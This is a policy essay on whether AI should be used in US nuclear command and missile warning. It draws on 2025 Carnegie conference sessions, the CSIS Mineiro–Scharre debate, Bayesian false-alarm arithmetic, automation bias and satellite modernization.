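Neither Carnegie's description of the panel nor Princeton's account of the simulation mentions AI. The closest thing to a panelist's opinion on AI is the podcast segment "Why AI won't solve the nuclear decision problem." In her summary of the interview, Riles describes the problem as political, psychological and democratic as well as technical. The panelists are not on record as saying that their account of time pressure has consequences for AI, so that connection is an inference.

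If software cut the assessment of an attack from six minutes to two and nothing else changed, the president would gain four minutes. That could be valuable, since Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. IDA made a similar case for decision support, arguing that better displays of critical information could help a president understand the situation sooner. IDA wanted these displays to complement the voice conference with advisers, not replace it.

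The preprint *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents a simple theoretical model in which stress, bias and fear of loss increase errors of judgment, more time reduces them, and deterrence fails past some threshold. The model does not measure these effects. In it, AI helps only if the person who decides gets the minutes it saves.

Faster assessments might not give the president more time to decide. Commanders who receive an assessment four minutes earlier may ask for a decision four minutes earlier, particularly if they fear for the silos or for the president's life. Planners could use the time to prepare more strike options, and the surveys suggest that adding options can make a strike more likely. An enemy could also see that the United States reacts faster and speed up its own process, and both sides would then lose the advantage. The outcome depends on the procedure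 around the software. A rule that reserves the extra minutes for checking the warning would help the president more than a further gain in speed.

Some of the president's questions also cannot be answered quickly. Software may work out where a missile will land, but radar data does not show whether an enemy general acted without orders.

### Why most alarms would be false

A faster assessment is useful only if it is correct, and accuracy is a misleading measure when the event being assessed almost never happens. The numbers below are hypothetical.

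Suppose a warning system examines rocket launches, fires, sensor faults and other suspicious events, and one in a million is a real nuclear attack. The system raises an alarm for 99.9 percent of real attacks and for only 0.1 percent of harmless events. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

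In a billion events there would be 1,000 attacks. The system would catch 999 of them but would also raise about a million false alarms, so about one alarm in a thousand would be real. At 1,000 events a year, the officers would see roughly one false alarm a year.

A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first one's. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars detect the missile itself, so a reflection that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. If a second sensor of the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the probability of a real attack rises from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent.

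An officer then reviews the alarm using information the sensors don't provide. Perhaps there is no crisis, only one missile is visible, and a neighboring country announced a satellite launch for that morning. Suppose the officer rejects 90 percent of the remaining false alarms and passes on 99 percent of real attacks. An alarm the officer passes on then has about a 91 percent chance of being real. The officer also dismisses one real attack in a hundred, which is easier to accept for a country that could still retaliate from submarines.

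Context can also make an alarm more credible. If a crisis makes an attack a hundred times more likely, so that one event in 10,000 is real, the chance that a single sensor's alarm is real rises from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. The officers would be right to take it more seriously, which is also why a false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis.

### How automation bias undoes the checks

Automation bias would be easy to develop in this job. The imaginary detector is right about 999 of every 1,000 harmless events, so an officer who watches it for years will learn to trust it. But nearly all of that experience comes from times when it raised no alarm, and the alarms it does raise are almost always false.

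An officer who approves whatever the software concludes adds no information, so the probability falls from 91 back to 50 percent. The president may never learn this, because the briefing will still include two sensors and a human confirmation.

Shared software makes this worse. Suppose one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, and whenever it misreads one, it has a 10 percent chance of misreading the other in the same way.

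| What confirmed the alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | 50% |
| Two independent sensors and an officer who checks | 91% |
| Two independent sensors and an officer who always agrees | 50% |
| Two sensors with shared software and an officer who always agrees | 1% |

The last three rows could look identical to a president with minutes left to decide. In each, two sensors and a person support the warning, but the chance of a real attack ranges from 91 percent to 1 percent. An attacker who managed to feed both sensors false data could produce the same effect as shared software.

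The obvious remedies aim to keep sensors and human judgments independent. Engineers could keep separate software for satellites and radars, even if a combined model scored better in tests. Officers could record their own judgment before they see the AI's assessment, and commanders could add unannounced false alarms to exercises to see who catches them. Officers need time to form their own view, and giving them that time is probably the best use of any minutes that AI saves.

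## The 2025 session on space-based command and the debate on AI around it

Independent sensors are of little use if they don't survive the start of a war. The United States is replacing many of the satellites it would depend on, and the April 2025 side session on space-based nuclear command covered this replacement. The panelists were Kaitlyn Johnson of the Space Force, Nivedita Raju of SIPRI and Peter L. Hays of George Washington University, whom the agenda lists as "Pete Hayes."

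### More satellites, and separate ones

According to the Carnegie Endowment's agenda, the Pentagon is moving to large numbers of missile-warning satellites in several kinds of orbit. It is also building communications satellites for nuclear operations that are largely separate from those serving conventional forces. Until now, every strategic communications satellite the United States deployed was also meant for tactical, or battlefield, use.

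A network with more satellites is harder to disable. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) begins with a question from General B. Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, who asks how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if he spread nuclear command across 400 of them. If a warning network could lose a quarter of its satellites before gaps appeared, an enemy would have to destroy three satellites in a network of eight to open a gap, and 101 in a network of 400.

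This arithmetic assumes that the enemy attacks satellites one at a time. Radiation from a nuclear explosion in low orbit could damage many of them at once, and US officials say that Russia is developing a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon. According to SpaceNews, Hays and Mineiro's study therefore recommends hardening the low-orbit satellites against radiation. Satellites in higher orbits might escape the damage, which is one reason to use several kinds of orbit. Shared software could be a similar weakness, since an attacker who found one flaw might be able to use it against the whole network.

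The effect on escalation is less clear. In the imaginary war between countries A and B, B lost a warning satellite and had to wonder whether A was preparing a nuclear first strike. If B had hundreds of satellites, it could still see A's missiles and could wait. But A might then attack more readily, expecting B to tolerate losing a few satellites, and the two governments could disagree widely about how many losses B would tolerate.

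Separate communications satellites are a more direct answer to entanglement. If A jams a satellite that carries only battlefield traffic, B doesn't have to worry about losing its ability to send nuclear orders. A also can't plausibly claim that it was targeting B's ships if it attacks a satellite built for nuclear orders. But conventional satellites lose some protection, because fear of a nuclear response may have kept A from attacking the shared ones. A also has to believe that the separation is real, and it can't tell from outside which messages a satellite carries.

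The organizers described no such separation for missile warning. A warning satellite that also helps conventional forces would still be a tempting target in a conventional war, even if there were many others. Separation probably does more to prevent accidental escalation, and having more satellites does more to protect against a deliberate attack, so the United States would benefit from making both changes to each kind of system.

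Work on space-based nuclear command has gone beyond planning. *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* cites a 2025 news article about a Space Force contract for new nuclear command satellites. Russia is modernizing its warning satellites, and China is developing its first. Warning satellites could reassure Chinese leaders that no attack is coming, but they would also make launch under attack more practical for China, with equipment its officers have little experience using. Carnegie has stayed involved in the subject through a project with the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organization. *From Silos to Strategy* (Brett and Samson, 2026) describes the project, which brings together specialists in nuclear policy, space security and commercial space.

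### AI and the new satellites

It is unknown whether the speakers connected any of this to AI, because the agenda page shows an error message where the session's video should be. The same problem affects the 2025 panels on missile defense and limited nuclear war, where AI could easily have come up. Carnegie asked the missile defense panel how China and Russia might respond to a much larger American system, and asked the limited nuclear war panel what pressures leaders would face to escalate after a limited strike.

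There is a practical connection, though, because hundreds of satellites would produce far more data than officers could look through, and software would have to sort it first. Nine months after the session, Hays (2026) argued in *On the Precipice* that the United States should include AI when modernizing its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), as long as it makes the system more resilient, leaves people in meaningful control and preserves strategic stability.

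Hays also describes two obstacles. The armed forces are only now converting many parts of NC3 from analog to digital, which makes AI easier to use but also exposes the system to cyberattacks that the old equipment did not face. The other obstacle is bureaucratic. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, formally leads the NC3 effort, but several other organizations share responsibility for it. That could make it hard to enforce any common rule about AI.

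### The CSIS debate

In a debate on January 24, 2025, three months before the conference, Hays's co-author, Sarah Mineiro, argued that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in NC3. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued against the motion. Heather Williams, by then director of the Project on Nuclear Issues at CSIS, introduced the debate.

Mineiro considered AI appropriate for almost all of NC3, except for launching nuclear weapons without human supervision, though she admitted that her position was "probably a little exaggerated for the purposes of debate." NC3 includes over 200 Pentagon programs, from radios to satellites, and AI already helps to design their chips and process missile warning data. These existing uses are a good argument against keeping AI out entirely, but they do little to justify using more of it.

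Her better argument was that if a machine can identify an incoming missile and work out its path sooner, the president has longer to think about the consequences of a decision. Scharre agreed that giving the president more time was an admirable goal but doubted that AI would achieve it. Officials have to decide whether to believe an algorithm's prediction, and if they don't trust it, they have one more uncertainty to deal with in an already chaotic situation.

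Scharre mainly objected that AI is unreliable and that keeping a person in the loop may not make up for this. In 2003, the highly automated Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Its operators were nominally in control, but they did not understand the system well enough to stop the mistake. An AI system in nuclear command might work well for years in peacetime, win its operators' trust and then fail in the first real crisis.

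He also told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received an alert in 1983 that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov thought a real surprise attack would involve many more, and he knew the Soviet warning satellites were new and might not work properly, so he reported a malfunction. According to Scharre, an AI would not have understood enough of the context to do this.

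That part of Scharre's case is weaker now because AI models have improved enormously since January 2025. A current model could easily point out that five missiles would make a strange first strike. But someone would still have to give it the relevant facts, and recognizing the next false alarm might depend on a fact nobody had thought to include.

Scharre's comparison with self-driving cars is more convincing. Developers improved the cars by testing them on real roads, where people would use them, and some of them had accidents. An AI system for nuclear warning can't be tested this way, and the accidents would be unacceptable. Human drivers are also bad enough that an imperfect machine can save lives. Nuclear command is harder to improve on, because it has had many frightening mistakes but no accidental nuclear war.

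Scharre had mentioned that in 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours, during which a plane carried them across the country without anyone noticing they were missing. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned both speakers, thought such mistakes might be a reason to use more automation, and suggested that an automatic reminder might have helped. Scharre agreed that simple checks could be useful and said his concern was systems too complex for their operators to understand.

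By the end, the two disagreed about less than the motion suggested:

| Use of AI | Mineiro | Scharre |
|---|---|---|
| Designing computer chips | In favor | In favor |
| War games and exercises | In favor | Did not address it |
| Sorting warning data and predicting a missile's path | In favor; her main use for AI | Opposed, because a crisis may differ from the training data |
| Generating options for a nuclear response | Opposed | Opposed |
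| Launching weapons without human supervision | Opposed | Opposed |

The dispute was mostly about warning data. Mineiro considered sorting these data a pattern recognition task, which machines do well, and wanted to leave judgment to people. But deciding that a pattern is an attack also takes judgment, and a president with a few minutes to decide can hardly repeat the analysis. Mineiro acknowledged that she had no easy answer to automation bias.

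Williams exposed another difficulty when she asked about accountability. Mineiro replied that a human always makes the decision and is therefore responsible for it. But when Williams asked whether one could always trace who was ultimately responsible for a bad decision if AI had contributed to the information behind it, Mineiro said no. Mineiro's position would be stronger if every AI assessment came with a record of the data behind it and the name of the officer who approved it.

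A good explanation from the AI might also help, and Scharre said that truly explainable AI would be a game changer. He distinguished it from AI that merely gives reasons for its answer, since those may not be how it reached the answer. An officer who reads a convincing but inaccurate explanation could be worse off than one who gets none.

### Different uses, different risks

Other people from the 2025 conference have worked on AI and nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who spoke on the panel about Russian nuclear threats, co-wrote a CNAS report on the subject in February 2025. Ankit Panda wrote a background paper for a roundtable of more than 60 specialists in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes the roundtable's discussion.

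Participants thought it unhelpful to be simply for or against AI in nuclear systems. They identified eight areas where it could be used: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. They saw research as one of the less risky areas and thought decision support could carry extreme risks.

Participants in the roundtable also thought that AI could improve the analysis of intelligence and surveillance data, but that using it to combine data from early-warning sites might make an accidental error more likely. Mineiro and Scharre had mostly passed over this distinction. Intelligence analysts, like the people who monitor nonproliferation agreements, usually have time to check the results, so AI is much easier to defend in their work than in missile warning, even if the software is equally accurate in both.

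These distinctions may not last once a tool is in use. The Federation of American Scientists warned of "function creep," in which a tool for a low-risk task gradually takes on more sensitive ones. For example, a program might begin by sorting satellite images. Its developers could then add an estimate of how likely an attack is, a ranking of possible targets, and finally a suggested response. Each step would look like a small improvement, so it would be sensible to require a review when the program is installed and again whenever it produces a new kind of output.

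One panelist questioned whether speed was desirable. Delay can help prevent escalation because it gives diplomats and officials time to talk to the other side. Mineiro's faster analysis would serve the same purpose if the president used the extra minutes to call Moscow or Beijing.

### American plans and the Biden-Xi statement

General Anthony Cotton, the commander of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in a March 2025 statement, which Hays quotes, that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making." He said that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, and that a person would stay in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

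This promise is broader than a ban on automatic launch, because it also covers the information that reaches the president. Missile warning is surely critical to informing that decision. But Cotton did not specify what the person in the loop has to do. An officer who studies the raw data for three minutes would seem to qualify, but so would one who clicks "approve" after three seconds and is in much the same position as the Patriot crews.

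Congress also made it policy, in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section's examples are the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. All three are closer to launch than to early warning, where the armed forces have the most obvious uses for AI.

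In January 2026 the Pentagon published an "AI-First" strategy for adopting AI faster across the armed forces. The strategy will probably make it harder for officers to argue for going slowly, though it does not show how quickly nuclear command will adopt AI. The roundtable's participants suggested that AI companies set limits of their own by refusing to let their systems have launch authority. But such limits depend partly on the customer. In February the Pentagon gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a deadline in a dispute over AI safeguards, and the Federation of American Scientists called the case a lesson in what happens when industry and government disagree.

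The main international commitment is Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on human control. Scharre called it "a huge diplomatic win" at the CSIS debate but said the next step was to work out what it meant in practice. Cotton had presented his ideas for AI in nuclear forces at CSIS only days after the statement, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system shows the president a 97 percent certainty of attack, one recommended response and a countdown. The president accepts the recommendation. Because a human made the decision, the system seems to meet the terms of the statement, even though the software selected nearly everything the president saw. To rule this out, the two leaders would also have had to cover warning, assessment and the preparation of options.

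Their statement involved only two nuclear-armed states, and Biden left office two months later. Cotton's testimony suggests that the American commitment continued under Donald Trump. In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists was still recommending explicit limits on AI in launch-related functions and a special testing regime for nuclear uses. The testing regime would have to cover how well people and AI work together, so it would include Cotton's three-minute and three-second officers.

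### Taking AI into treaty talks

Diplomats could try to extend the commitment to more countries through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined. In a 2024 article for Carnegie, Lindsay Rand, who moderated a careers session for young professionals at the 2025 conference, warned that such efforts might achieve nothing if they discuss AI too generally, or might even weaken existing agreement on reducing nuclear risks.

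The roundtable's experience supports her. Participants said that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, while developers don't know enough about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in them. Diplomats would bring the same confusion to a much larger meeting, where some delegations might also use AI to avoid talking about disarmament. Even a single meeting could mix up nuclear command with quite different subjects. ThreatBeat's *AI and the bomb*, for example, advertises a Carnegie panel on whether AI could help states build nuclear weapons or help inspectors catch them doing so, though it is unclear whether the event took place.

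The opposite risk is that nobody discusses the subject until the systems are in service. New START has expired, so governments have fewer established forums for raising it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends building norms and confidence step by step instead of looking for an AI version of the existing nuclear treaties. Governments could start with a narrow question, such as whether software may ever send a missile warning to a president before an officer has checked it.
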